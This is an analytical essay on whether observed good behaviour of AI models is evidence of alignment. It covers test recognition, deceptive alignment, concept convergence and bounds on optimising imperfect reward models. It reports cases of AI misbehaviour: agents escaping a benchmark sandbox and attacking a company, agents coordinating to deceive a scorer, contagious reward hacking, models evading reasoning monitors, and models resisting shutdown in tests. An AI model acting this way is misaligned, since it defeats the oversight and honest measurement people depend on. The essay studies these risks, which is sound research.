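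An average also treats failures alike unless the testers weight them by harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, which an AI classifier sorted by severity. The classifier rated 40.7 percent as negligible and 3.4 percent, or 121 incidents, as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are probably more likely to post about a lost database than about a session without problems. The collection therefore can't show how often agents fail, but it suggests how much the damage varies when they do.

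Some serious recent failures took place during tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their offline environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal writes that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer. The following month, UK AISI reported that agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorized actions online during a safety evaluation (Scientific American, *AI agents went rogue again*, 2026). OpenAI based its test of whether models exceed their authorized target on the Hugging Face incident. GPT-6 Astra's 0 percent on that test is good evidence that OpenAI fixed something like that problem, but the test may not cover the next incident.

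An average can also depend on circumstances that change after testing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. If one agent in 100 had a cheating neighbor, the overall rate would be about 2.4 percent. If half did, it would be 23 percent with the same models. In another experiment, agents were given a new problem with no teammates' work to copy. Those that had earlier seen a teammate's cheat accepted cheated 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for those that had seen no one's work.

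### Opportunities no test can offer

Pessimists mainly ask what an AI would do if it could really take control from people. Researchers can't test this directly, because they would have to give an AI that opportunity, and if it took control, the catastrophe would already have happened. In the thousand-option example, the tests missed the worthless option because it wasn't yet available.

Researchers can simulate an opportunity to seize power, but a capable AI might notice that it isn't real. They can also give AIs real opportunities for smaller misdeeds, such as deleting another team's file. Good behavior in these cases is some evidence of restraint, but an AI might refrain because it would gain little or would probably get caught, and neither reason would apply to a takeover that was sure to succeed.

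Carlsmith accepts much of this. He calls an input dangerous if it gives an AI the option of going rogue, and he thinks safety depends on how the AI acts on the dangerous inputs it actually receives. People can limit the number of these inputs by restricting what the AI can do. But the AI has to behave well the first time it receives one where failure would be catastrophic, and he doesn't think present evidence shows how to ensure that.

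### Models that recognize a test

Even a very realistic test is less informative if the model can tell it is a test. Suppose a model recognizes 90 percent of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves 10 percent of the time when it thinks the situation is real. Testers will measure a failure rate of 1 percent, while users will experience 10 percent.

OpenAI looks for what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers metagaming in both evaluations and training. Another model reads the tested model's written reasoning for signs of metagaming, so the check misses a model that recognizes a test without writing that it has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than its predecessor. In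 some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

A model can recognize tests without affecting their results, as long as it behaves the same way in tests and in real use. Being able to evade a monitor also doesn't show that a model is inclined to do so. But these abilities weaken one of Garriga-Alonso's arguments from 2025, that the models' written reasoning was mostly honest and had never shown them scheming. The better a model is at keeping things out of that reasoning, the weaker the evidence from finding no scheming there.

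Testers can reduce the problem by taking their inputs from real use. OpenAI tried to forecast GPT-6 Astra's misaligned behavior by simulating its deployment on the company's own Codex traffic. These tasks should look less like tests than invented scenarios do, and the failure rate applies more directly to the work that OpenAI's staff will give the model. But the tasks contain only the opportunities to misbehave that come up in that work.

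### Good behavior for strategic reasons

A model might also behave well to protect a goal that nobody intended. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems* and give three conditions for it. The model must care about what happens after the current round of training, understand that training will change its goal if it behaves badly, and expect this threat to end eventually. Such a model has a reason to act exactly as its developers want until the threat ends. Its good behavior therefore reveals very little about its goal, because a model with the intended goal would act the same way.

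An example with invented numbers shows how this limits the optimists' inference. Suppose a developer thinks a new model could be well-meaning, careless or strategic. A careless model fails 1 percent of tests, and the other two kinds never fail.

| Kind of model | Probability before testing | Probability after 500 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning | 50% | 83% |
| Careless | 40% | 0.4% |
| Strategic | 10% | 17% |

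The clean tests almost rule out carelessness, so the developer is right to be more confident that the model means well. But the probability that it is strategic has risen too. The odds between these two explanations are still 5 to 1, as they were before testing, and more clean tests wouldn't change them.

The result depends on the strategic model passing every test. If it also failed 1 percent of tests, 500 passes without a failure would leave the developer more than 99 percent confident that the model had good goals. Optimists can therefore reply that a model too weak to hide its goals reliably would have revealed bad ones by now. This reply was good for the chatbots of 2023, but it gets weaker as models get better at recognizing tests and evading monitors, unless researchers find evidence about goals that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

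Hubinger's point also doesn't show that strategic models are common. The 10 percent in the table is an assumption, and someone who starts at 0.1 percent will end at about 0.2 percent. We can't determine from behavior how likely training was to produce such a model.

### Whether the good cases count

Carlsmith complains that people worried about alignment "often try to have the evidence both ways". They treated the outbursts of Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023, as evidence that alignment is hard, but they don't treat the scarcity of similar incidents since then as evidence that it is easy. They also learn from bad behavior on inputs unlike those in training but ignore good behavior on such inputs. Carlsmith allows that someone could consistently treat neither good nor bad behavior as evidence and use the bad cases only as illustrations.

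His complaint rests on basic probability. If seeing a model misbehave should make people more worried, then seeing it behave well must make them less worried, at least slightly. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) expresses one half of this inference in its title. Anyone who accepts that half must also accept that a model that doesn't cheat on such tasks is somewhat less likely to cause larger problems.

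But the two halves needn't be equally strong. Suppose a dangerous model would misbehave in 10 percent of tests and a safe one in 1 percent. One bad result multiplies the odds of danger by 10, while one good result divides them by only 1.1, so it takes about 24 good results to cancel a bad one. A pessimist can therefore give each bad result much more weight than each good one without being inconsistent. But today's models have produced a great many good results, and a pessimist who gives them no weight needs a reason.

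A pessimist can discount good behavior on familiar inputs by appealing to deceptive alignment, since a strategically deceptive model would behave well on them too. But such a model would also avoid clumsy, obvious cheating, so a pessimist who makes this argument can't treat that kind of cheating as a sign of strategic deception. The cheating is better evidence for a different worry, that training gives models goals or habits nobody intended.

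Carlsmith also considers the apparent goals of models that misbehaved. Some have deceived people or resisted shutdown in tests, but mostly to finish a task or to pursue a goal people easily recognize, such as being helpful. He has not yet seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue for a really strange goal, though he says this could change fast. He still thinks it quite plausible that the models' motivations are strange, and compares the models to image classifiers, which make some mistakes no human would make but can be reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures unlike those in their training.

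### How far the evidence reaches

Test results directly support claims about the inputs tested. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8 percent of runs across Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, using Gray Swan's prompts and definition of cheating. We can reasonably expect a similar rate on other tasks of the same kinds, unless they differ in some important way, such as whether the agent can see a teammate cheat. To expect a similar rate on very different tasks, we need some explanation of why the model behaved well, particularly since alignment training sometimes improves behavior only on cases close to those used in training.

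Carlsmith's own hope requires only a fairly short extension, to AIs just capable enough to transform research, including alignment research. If they follow instructions safely about as reliably as today's models do, he thinks people could get an enormous amount of useful work out of them before anyone has to trust a superintelligence. He still thinks it is "extremely dangerous" to rely on AIs smarter than humans to turn down chances to take power, when their drives may be strange and alien.

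## Closeness measured by concepts and internal representations

We need some idea of why models behave well in familiar situations before we can expect them to behave well in unfamiliar ones. Many optimists point to the human concepts that language models learn from text people have written. When developers later reward a model for honest answers, it already has a concept of honesty that its goal could be based on. If its goal is based on that concept, the model should be honest in new situations too, because it will recognize honesty there about as well as people do.

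Carlsmith uses this point against the comparison with evolution. Natural selection couldn't make our ancestors want genetic fitness as such, because nobody had that concept until recently. He adds that researchers who look inside models often find representations people can recognize, though he warns of serious selection effects. Researchers are presumably more likely to notice and report the recognizable ones.

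### Faces without noses

Grace objects to *Value is Fragile* by comparing values to faces. Someone describing a face in writing might forget the nostrils, and a child drawing one from memory might forget the nose. She thinks leaving boredom out of a description of human values is the same kind of mistake. But when she looked at portraits on a website of computer-generated people, she found almost none that were badly misshapen, though she once saw one made of neon green goo. She finds it plausible that an AI that learned her values as well as image generators have learned faces would carry them out better than she does.

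Grace also argues that if people learn much of their morality from examples, an AI's values might differ from ours by about as much as ours differ from each other's, because the differences between people would come from a process like the one that trains an AI. More data should further shrink the gap between the AI's values and ours. She makes an exception for an AI that only pretends to have the intended goal, since its real goal could be almost anything.

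The comparison is good evidence that learned concepts rarely lack a whole component. But the website shows faces that the network typically produces, so it doesn't show what the network's highest-scoring face would look like, and a strong optimizer looks for the highest score.

### Why different minds might share concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, gives one reason to think that an AI would also learn concepts like fairness and flourishing, which are harder to photograph than faces. The hypothesis is that for most physical systems, a short summary contains nearly everything that matters to the rest of the world, and that many different kinds of learner will arrive at about the same summaries. For example, a gear has a huge number of atoms, but to predict what it does to the rest of a machine, you mostly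 need to know the angle it has turned through. An engineer and an AI would both find that angle useful. Wentworth thinks alignment would be dramatically simpler if the hypothesis were true.

Commenters on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* raised good objections. One expected the hypothesis to work better for "trees" than for "justice", because our idea of justice probably depends on social instincts with a long and chaotic evolutionary history. Another pointed out that even people in similar surroundings can have very different concepts. Traditional Polynesian navigators kept track of a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position relative to the stars. Some anthropologists took the island for an emergency refuge, although it sometimes didn't exist.

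Wentworth replied that people can use different concepts without the concepts being vague. A tribe on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but two people who have the concept won't have slightly different versions of it, because natural concepts don't come arbitrarily close together. He thinks this explains how we learn a word from a few examples. If he is right, an AI wouldn't have a subtly wrong concept of snow, but it could still use a different concept from ours. Wentworth has given a probability of 85 percent or more that the things people care about are natural abstractions, and he is less sure about human values themselves.

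Yudkowsky expects the overlap between human and AI concepts to depend on the subject. He wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI, but he expects bigger differences in concepts that depend on how the thinker's own mind works. His example is "easy to understand", since an AI may have nothing like mental effort. He puts human values in the same group. Wentworth accepts that an AI wouldn't use such a concept the way we do, but thinks it might still need one to predict people.

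*Natural Latents* (2025) gives mathematical conditions under which one agent's concepts translate into another's. Identical predictions don't guarantee this, because two agents can make them using quite different hidden variables. Roughly, knowing the first agent's variable must make the separate parts of the data independent of one another, and it must be possible to work out the variable even when a part is missing. The bias of a die meets both conditions quite well over thousands of rolls. Once you know the bias, one roll tells you nothing more about the next, and you can estimate the bias without any particular roll. If the other agent's variables also make the parts of the data independent, they determine the first agent's variable. Small violations weaken this result only to a limited extent. It is unknown whether "justice" comes close to meeting the conditions.

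### How to compare two models' representations

When a model processes an input, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, which researchers call a representation. We can't compare two models' lists number by number, because the lists may differ in length and their positions don't correspond. But we can ask whether the models place the same inputs close together. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) describes a popular way of doing this, the mutual nearest-neighbor score:

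1. Collect *n* pictures with captions. Give the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model.
2. For each picture, find the *k* other pictures whose representations are closest to it. Do the same for its caption.
3. Calculate what share of the *k* neighbors the two models have in common.
4. Average that share over all *n* pairs.

A score of 1 means that the models share every neighbor, and 0 means that they share none. The usual test has 1,024 pairs (*n*) and 10 neighbors (*k*). If two models share 2 of the 10 neighbors on average, their score is 0.2. Two unrelated models would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, which is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. A score of 0.2 is therefore about 20 times what chance would produce, although the models still differ on an average of 8 neighbors out of 10.

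Other scores use the similarities between all pairs of inputs. The best known is centered kernel alignment (CKA). If two models produced only independent random noise, each with *r* times as many dimensions as there were inputs, the basic version of CKA would be about *r*/(1 + *r*). For *r* = 8 that is 0.89, which looks like strong agreement.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) addresses this problem and a related one. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances at a high score. To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues randomly reassign the captions to the pictures many times and repeat the calculation each time, including the search for the best match. They then find a threshold *t* that only about 5 percent of the shuffled scores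 exceed. A real score *s* at or below *t* becomes 0, and a higher one becomes (*s* − *t*)/(1 − *t*). For example, if *t* is 0.02, a score of 0.20 becomes about 0.18.

### Evidence for convergence

The hypothesis in the title, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, more capable language models should have representations more similar to those of vision models. Gröger and colleagues tested this on 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models.

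| Similarity score | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA (all pairs) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (overall shape) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They conclude that better models increasingly place the same inputs near each other, but that there is little evidence that the distances between those neighbors, or the overall arrangement, also match. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the scores differ in what they compare as well as in how large a neighborhood they cover. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that correcting for the choice of the best match among many layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so they consider global convergence an open question.

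Agreement about which concepts are neighbors is a weak test for moral concepts, because two models could both place "letting a patient die" close to "killing a patient" and still draw the line between permissible and impermissible acts in different places.

Some of the similarity may also have little to do with learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Models with random, untrained weights had an average similarity score (CKA) of 0.864, while trained models averaged 0.612. Part of the similarity therefore seems to come from the models' shared architecture. The trained models were similar mainly in how they processed their inputs, and much less in how they then reached an answer. They were also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. *The Concept of Representation in ML*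 (2026) suggests that some measured similarity could be spurious correlation, and recommends examining how a system uses its representations to perform a task.

Other researchers find the evidence more convincing. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", both between models and between models and the human brain, but says there is no consensus on what the representations converge to. *Natural Latents* also says there is ample evidence that people and AI systems share many concepts. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the hypothesis to predict that larger models, models trained on more kinds of tasks, and models that handle both pictures and text should all match brain data more closely.

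Brain data can also reveal concepts that people share. A commenter on Wentworth's essay describes a 2011 experiment by Shinkareva and colleagues, who recorded brain activity while people read the names of tools and dwellings or looked at drawings of them. They trained a classifier on the word data from all but one person, then used it to sort the remaining person's responses to the drawings. The classifier was reliable for 8 of the 12 people, which suggests that people represent tools and dwellings in similar ways. But this is weak evidence that people agree about a concept like consent, and so is similar evidence from most captioned pictures.

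### Having a concept, applying it and aiming for it

Even perfect agreement between representations would leave open what a model's goal is. "The model has our concept of honesty" could mean any of these:

| Claim about the model | What would support it |
|---|---|
| It can represent honesty | Its internal numbers differ consistently between honest and dishonest statements |
| It judges honesty as people do | Its verdicts match people's on many cases, including unusual ones |
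| Its goal uses the concept | It picks honest options because they are honest, even when a lie would earn a better grade |

A skilled con artist fits the first two descriptions but not the last. He needs an excellent concept of honesty to predict what will make a victim suspicious. Finding that a model's choices depend on its concept of honesty wouldn't be enough either, because the con artist's choices depend on one too. We would also need to know whether the model uses the concept to choose what to aim for, or only to predict how people will react.

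This distinction was at the center of a debate that began with Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Barnett argued that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded and Soares leads, used to describe two hard problems for developers: specifying a function that measures how good any outcome is, and making an AI care about that function. In one of Yudkowsky's parables, a person whose mother is in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its center, and the wish can come true in ways that kill her. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom fills a cauldron until the room floods, and called it "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI.

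Barnett thinks GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, showed that specifying a value function was easier than MIRI had suggested. The model gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what users meant. He says this goes beyond understanding human values, since a system that merely understood them could lie about them or stay silent. Developers could ask a later model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as a value function about as reliable as an ordinary person. Barnett says he isn't claiming that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AIs not to understand them.

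Yudkowsky answered that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He argued that the hard part is getting human values into what the AI wants, and that this is harder because those values are complex. He compared progress on prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if the machine could be built but don't remove the main obstacle to building it. Barnett protested that he hadn't made the claim Yudkowsky was answering. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language this well so early.

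Other participants considered whether an AI's goal needs to contain all of human values if a language model can judge outcomes. Perhaps the goal could be a short instruction to do whatever the language model rates as good. One critic replied that "phone a random person and ask what's good" is also a short instruction, and that nobody thinks it solves alignment. Someone else answered that a stranger would be too slow and know too little about the situation, whereas a language model inside the AI could use all the information the AI has.

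The optimists are right that a short instruction is an easier target than a long description. But "do what the language model calls good" and "get the language model to call this good" are both short, and they lead to the same actions in most familiar cases. As another commenter put it, a better model of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including the wrong ones, so the intended goal has to become easier for training to find than the alternatives.

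The pessimists also have a reason to expect understanding to come more easily than caring. Training a model to predict text corrects false beliefs about chemistry or psychology because they lead to bad predictions, but it doesn't correct the wrong preferences, since a model can predict just as well with them. Developers also grade how the finished assistant behaves, which puts some pressure on its preferences. How much depends on whether the wrong preferences show up in the graded behavior.

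One commenter asked Yudkowsky's side how they knew that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and didn't share them. Barnett's evidence strongly supports the claim that GPT-4 judges ordinary cases much as people do, but doesn't show whether GPT-4's goal uses those judgments. A year later, Barnett restated his point in terms of behavior, saying that language models usually follow an instruction as the user meant it instead of taking it to a literal extreme.

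### The most cat-like picture

In the original essay, Barnett mentions that one could hypothetically connect an adequate value function to a generic maximizer and get a benevolent AI. This would settle what the AI cares about, because it would maximize the function by design. But human-level judgment about ordinary outcomes might not be enough, because the maximizer would look for the outcome the function rated highest, and the function would have to be right about that outcome.

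A reader of Grace's essay proposed testing this kind of optimism on a small scale. The test is to find the picture that a cat-recognition network rates as most cat-like and see whether it looks like a cat.

Adversarial examples give a reason for doubt. These inputs, often ordinary photographs with changes too small for people to notice, make a classifier give a wrong answer. An attacker makes one by calculating how each pixel affects the classifier's score and changing every pixel slightly in the direction that makes an error more likely. As a simplified example, suppose a picture consists of 150,000 numbers, and raising any one of them by 1 moves the "cat" score up or down by 0.01. Changing every number by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 15. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.04. A classifier can therefore handle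 random blemishes very well and still fail when something searches for its weaknesses.

Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that help predict the right label but mean nothing to people. A classifier's concept of a cat can therefore be accurate on photographs and still depend partly on things we wouldn't count as cat-like.

An AI that maximizes its concept of human welfare will find whatever scores highest on that concept. This search can expose the concept's errors even if, as an optimist could reply, nobody is attacking it. Researchers have run the same kind of search on image networks, starting from noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to make the network respond more strongly. Without further constraints, a search for a cat, for example, produces noise and repetitive fine patterns that don't look like a cat or anything else in particular.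 To get recognizable pictures, researchers have to add rules that favor natural-looking images.

The number of possible pictures helps explain this. A gray picture of just 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10 to the power of 24,000 possible versions. The classifier is trained to tell cats from other things in photographs, which are a minute fraction of these. Almost any scoring rule that works on the photographs would succeed in training, however it scored the other pictures. If whiskers and fur raise the score, a picture filled with fragments of whiskers and fur can easily score higher than any photograph of a real cat.

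### Typical faces and likeliest faces

Someone who shares Grace's view might say that an image classifier is the wrong comparison, since a generator has to learn everything that makes a face look real. Newer generators are also much better than the ones that made her examples. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) examines the images that these newer generators score highest.

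A diffusion model generates a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. It also assigns every possible picture a likelihood, meaning how probable that picture is under the model. Normally the model draws samples at random, and these look like the training images. Karczewski and colleagues built a sampler that steers toward the most likely pictures instead. It almost always produced pictures with a higher likelihood than normal sampling did, but these were blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry photographs, depending on how much noise remained when the steering began. The training data contained no cartoons. On a dataset of faces, the model's likelihood estimates had a 97 percent correlation with the amount of information in the image, and blurring a picture raised its likelihood.

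A model can behave like this without having made any mistake. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But more than 10^28 sequences have 60 heads and only one has 100, so anyone who flips the coin 100 times will see about 60 heads and practically never 100. Someone who knew the coin's exact odds and searched for the most likely sequence would find one that looks nothing like a typical result.

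Detailed pictures of faces are like the sequences with 60 heads. Each one is improbable because its hairs and shadows could have been different in many ways, but together they make up nearly all of the model's output. A plain, blurry picture has fewer details that could have been different, so it is more probable. Karczewski and colleagues note an earlier suggestion that image generators work well because they avoid very unlikely pictures, and argue that the generators also avoid very likely ones.

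Grace's faces are therefore good evidence about an AI that uses its concept of a good life to produce typical examples, as an image generator does with its concept of a face. They are much weaker evidence about an AI that searches for the highest-scoring example. The diffusion result doesn't show that such a search would end badly, because likelihood measures how probable a picture is, not how good a face it shows. A learned concept of welfare might be more reliable under optimization, but we couldn't find out whether it is by looking at typical samples, however good.

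## When one kind of closeness guarantees another

Some measurements of a learned goal could show whether it is safe to optimize hard, which typical samples can't show. These measurements would rely on theorems of the form "if the learned goal is this close to the intended one, then pursuing it loses at most this much value". Most of the proofs use only school algebra.

### Close on every option

Let *T*(*x*) be the score of an option *x* under the intended goal, and *L*(*x*) its score under the learned goal. The goals are uniformly close if these scores differ by at most some fixed amount *e* on every option the AI can reach. Suppose the AI picks *a*, the option with the highest learned score, while the option that is really best is *b*. Then:

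1. *T*(*a*) ≥ *L*(*a*) − *e*, because the AI overrates *a* by at most *e*.
2. *L*(*a*) ≥ *L*(*b*), because the AI picked *a*.
3. *L*(*b*) ≥ *T*(*b*) − *e*, because the AI underrates *b* by at most *e*.

Together these give *T*(*a*) ≥ *T*(*b*) − 2*e*, so the regret is at most 2*e*. In the thousand-option example, *e* was 0.01 on the familiar options, so the AI could lose at most 0.02 there. If the best option is worth 1, another is worth 0.98, and both have a learned score of 0.99, the AI may pick the second, losing the full 2*e*.

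The guarantee doesn't depend on the number of options. A superintelligence that searched a trillion options perfectly would still lose at most 0.02. An AI that settled for an option within *s* of the top learned score could lose up to 2*e* + *s*, so under uniform closeness a more thorough search improves the guarantee.

Wentworth concludes that Goodhart problems are about "generalization, not approximation". Maximizing a proxy that is nearly right everywhere is safe. The proxies that fail in practice are nearly right in one region but not even roughly right well outside it.

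So if "slightly different values" means uniformly close scores, value fragility is false. Yudkowsky's AI without boredom is not a counterexample, because it gives the endlessly repeated day a score far from the one people would give.

The bound also helps explain why the recommendation system did so well when it gave diversity and well-being 10 percent too little weight. Those two attributes could never add up to more than about 14.1, so no score was off by more than 1.41, and the system could lose at most 2.83 out of 20. It lost 0.03. Grace's view of slight errors in weight is therefore well supported, provided that the attributes have limits. If an attribute could grow without limit, a 10 percent error in its weight could distort the scores by any amount.

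Larger errors of weight can lead to bad outcomes even if the AI cares about all the right things. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI that wants more of every attribute people want more of, but trades them off differently. Such an AI will reach a point where no attribute can rise unless another falls, but it may be the worst such point for people. A restaurant AI that cares about both customer satisfaction and the number of meals served might sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

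How much people lose depends on which combinations of attributes are possible. In one of their examples, people value amounts *a* and *b* of two attributes at 2*a* + *b*, and the AI values them at *a* + 2*b*. If *a* and *b* can add up to at most 10, the AI chooses 10 of *b* and none of *a*, so people get 10 when they could have had 20. If instead the squares of *a* and *b* can add up to at most 100, the AI chooses a mixture, and people get 17.9 out of a possible 22.4.

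Uniform closeness would justify a lot of optimism, but nobody knows how to check for it in a powerful AI, because testers can't examine options that nobody has thought of yet.

### Small errors that add up

An AI that acts over many steps can also turn small errors into a large one. Researchers often model such an AI as receiving a reward at each step and maximizing the total

*r*₀ + *g* *r*₁ + *g*² *r*₂ + …

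where the discount factor *g*, a number below 1, makes later rewards count less. If each learned reward is off by at most *e*, the total is off by at most *e* times the sum 1 + *g* + *g*² + …. Call this sum *S*. Multiplying it by *g* removes only the first term, so *gS* = *S* − 1, and therefore *S* = 1/(1 − *g*). The total is off by at most *e*/(1 − *g*), and by the same three steps as before, the regret is at most 2*e*/(1 − *g*). When *e* is 0.01 and *g* is 0.99, that comes to 2.

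How much a loss of 2 matters depends on the total the AI could earn. If it can earn up to 1 at every step, that total is 100, so the loss is minor.

But suppose people only want the AI to finish a job, for a one-time reward of 1. The learned goal gives 0.99 for finishing and 0.01 for every step on which the job remains unfinished, so the reward at each step is off by no more than 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, finishing at once earns the AI 0.99, while never finishing earns it 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. So the AI never finishes, and people get none of what they wanted.

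### Close on average

Since testers can't check every option, they usually estimate an average error or an error rate. In the thousand-option example, the average error was below 0.012 and the AI still lost everything. We might hope a stricter limit on the average would prevent this.

Cross and colleagues first consider tests that limit how often a learned score may differ from the intended one. They prove that if people consider no option perfect, a single wrong score is enough for disaster, because the learned goal can give the maximum score to the worst option. The test therefore excludes every catastrophic goal only if it allows no errors.

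Their example is an AI that controls two switches at a railway junction. People give a score of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to diverting one of them, depending on which, and 0 to diverting both, which makes them crash. The AI agrees about the first three settings but gives the crash a score of 1. It is wrong about one of the four settings, which a test should catch. But 20 switches have more than a million settings, so an AI that was wrong about one of them would pass a test that allowed one error in a million.

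The result is less bleak if people consider many options perfect. An AI that gives a perfect option the full score might choose it, so an AI whose goal is certain to lead to catastrophe must score every perfect option wrongly, and at least one other option too. If a tenth of all options are perfect, the AI must score more than a tenth of all options wrongly. An AI with fewer errors might still choose badly, depending on how it breaks ties.

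Cross and colleagues also cover worlds that vary continuously, with tests that ignore errors below some tolerance. However small the tolerance and the permitted error rate, some catastrophic goal passes. They build one by taking people's own goal and adding a very thin spike in value at the worst possible state. If the spike is thin enough, random checks will almost always miss it, but a strong optimizer will seek it out.

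They say this goal is not particularly natural, and emphasize that they have shown only that such goals exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Machine learning tends to favor simple functions, which might make spikes rare. But which functions count as simple depends on the language used to describe them, and they note that the choice of language can make a given function's probability as large or small as you like. The theorem therefore removes one reason for optimism, but it isn't a reason to expect catastrophe.

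### Searching a limited number of options

Knowing the average error is much more useful if we also know how hard the AI searches. In best-of-*n* selection, a system draws *n* options at random and takes the one with the highest learned score. When developers use this method with language models, the language model writes *n* answers and a reward model, typically trained to predict which answers people will prefer, picks one.

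In the thousand-option example, suppose the bad option has a one-in-a-million chance of coming up on each draw and, for simplicity, that the learned scores of the familiar options are exactly right. The only error is then 1.5 on the bad option, so the average error over random draws is 0.0000015. The system picks the bad option whenever it comes up, because that option has the highest learned score. The chance that it comes up at least once in n draws is 1 − 0.999999ⁿ.

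| Options drawn (*n*) | Chance of picking the bad option | *n* times the average error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 percent | 0.00015 |
| 1 million | 63 percent | 1.5 |
| 10 million | 99.995 percent | 15 |

The learned goal and its average error are the same in every row. With 100 draws, the system makes the disastrous choice about one time in 10,000, and with 10 million draws it almost always does.

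The guarantee in the last column holds for any learned goal. An option is at most *n* times as likely to come up in *n* draws as in one. The system can only pick an option it has drawn, so best-of-*n* is at most *n* times as likely to pick any given option as a single draw is. Each option's error therefore counts at most *n* times as much as it did in the average, and the expected error on the chosen option is at most *n* times the average error.

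We can bound the loss in the same way. If the system doesn't pick the best option it drew, its loss relative to that option is at most the error on its pick plus the error on the best option. Both are among the *n* draws, so the expected loss is also at most the expected total error across the draws, which is *n* times the average error. With 100 draws, this guarantees a very small expected loss. With a million, the bound is more than all the value available, so it guarantees nothing.

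*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses the average squared error instead. Applied to squared errors, our argument shows that the expected error is at most √*n* times the typical error, meaning the square root of the average squared error. This bound is tighter when small errors are spread over many options. If the typical error is 0.01, the bound is 0.1 for 100 draws and 1 for 10,000. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss grows at roughly this rate.

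Drawing very few options doesn't solve the problem, because they may not include a good one. Huang and colleagues' full bound has one part for the risk of drawing nothing good, which shrinks as *n* grows, and another for the risk of choosing an error, which grows with *n*. The best *n* is somewhere in between, and they warn that developers may be unable to tell where, especially for a single prompt.

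They also prove a limit on every way of selecting answers with an imperfect reward model. The limit depends on coverage, which roughly means how often the language model already produces the kind of answer we want. If one in *C* of the model's answers is good, then for any selection method there are cases in which it falls short by at least a quarter of √*C* times the reward model's typical error. With a typical error of 0.01, that is 0.025 if one answer in 100 is good, and 0.25 if one in 10,000 is. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) derives a similar limit for methods that compare answers with each other instead of scoring each one separately. Their shortfall also grows as the error rises and coverage falls.

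A small average error guarantees less about an AI's search for extraordinarily good outcomes when those outcomes are rarer among the options developers can test. This matters for any plan that relies on the AI finding them.

Huang and colleagues designed a method that is cautious about choosing rare answers, so that drawing more answers can't push its performance below a set level. A quantilizer, which picks at random from a top fraction of the options instead of the best one, also limits how much more likely any option becomes.

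### Rare but enormous errors

Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to raise its score from a reward model. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, measured by KL divergence. This is the average logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one, weighted by the new probabilities.

Unlike best-of-*n*, a KL penalty puts no fixed limit on how much more likely an output can become. Making an output a billion times as likely adds almost nothing to the penalty if the model still produces it very rarely.

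Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this is a serious weakness if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, which means that huge errors are rare but not extremely rare. (This is the same Garriga-Alonso who later argued that alignment will happen by default.) Suppose that the original model produces an output with an error of *t* with probability 1/*t*². Training can add 10 to the average score by raising that probability to 10/*t*:

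| Size of the error | Old probability | New probability | Added to the average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | about 10 | 0.08 |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | 0.00015 |
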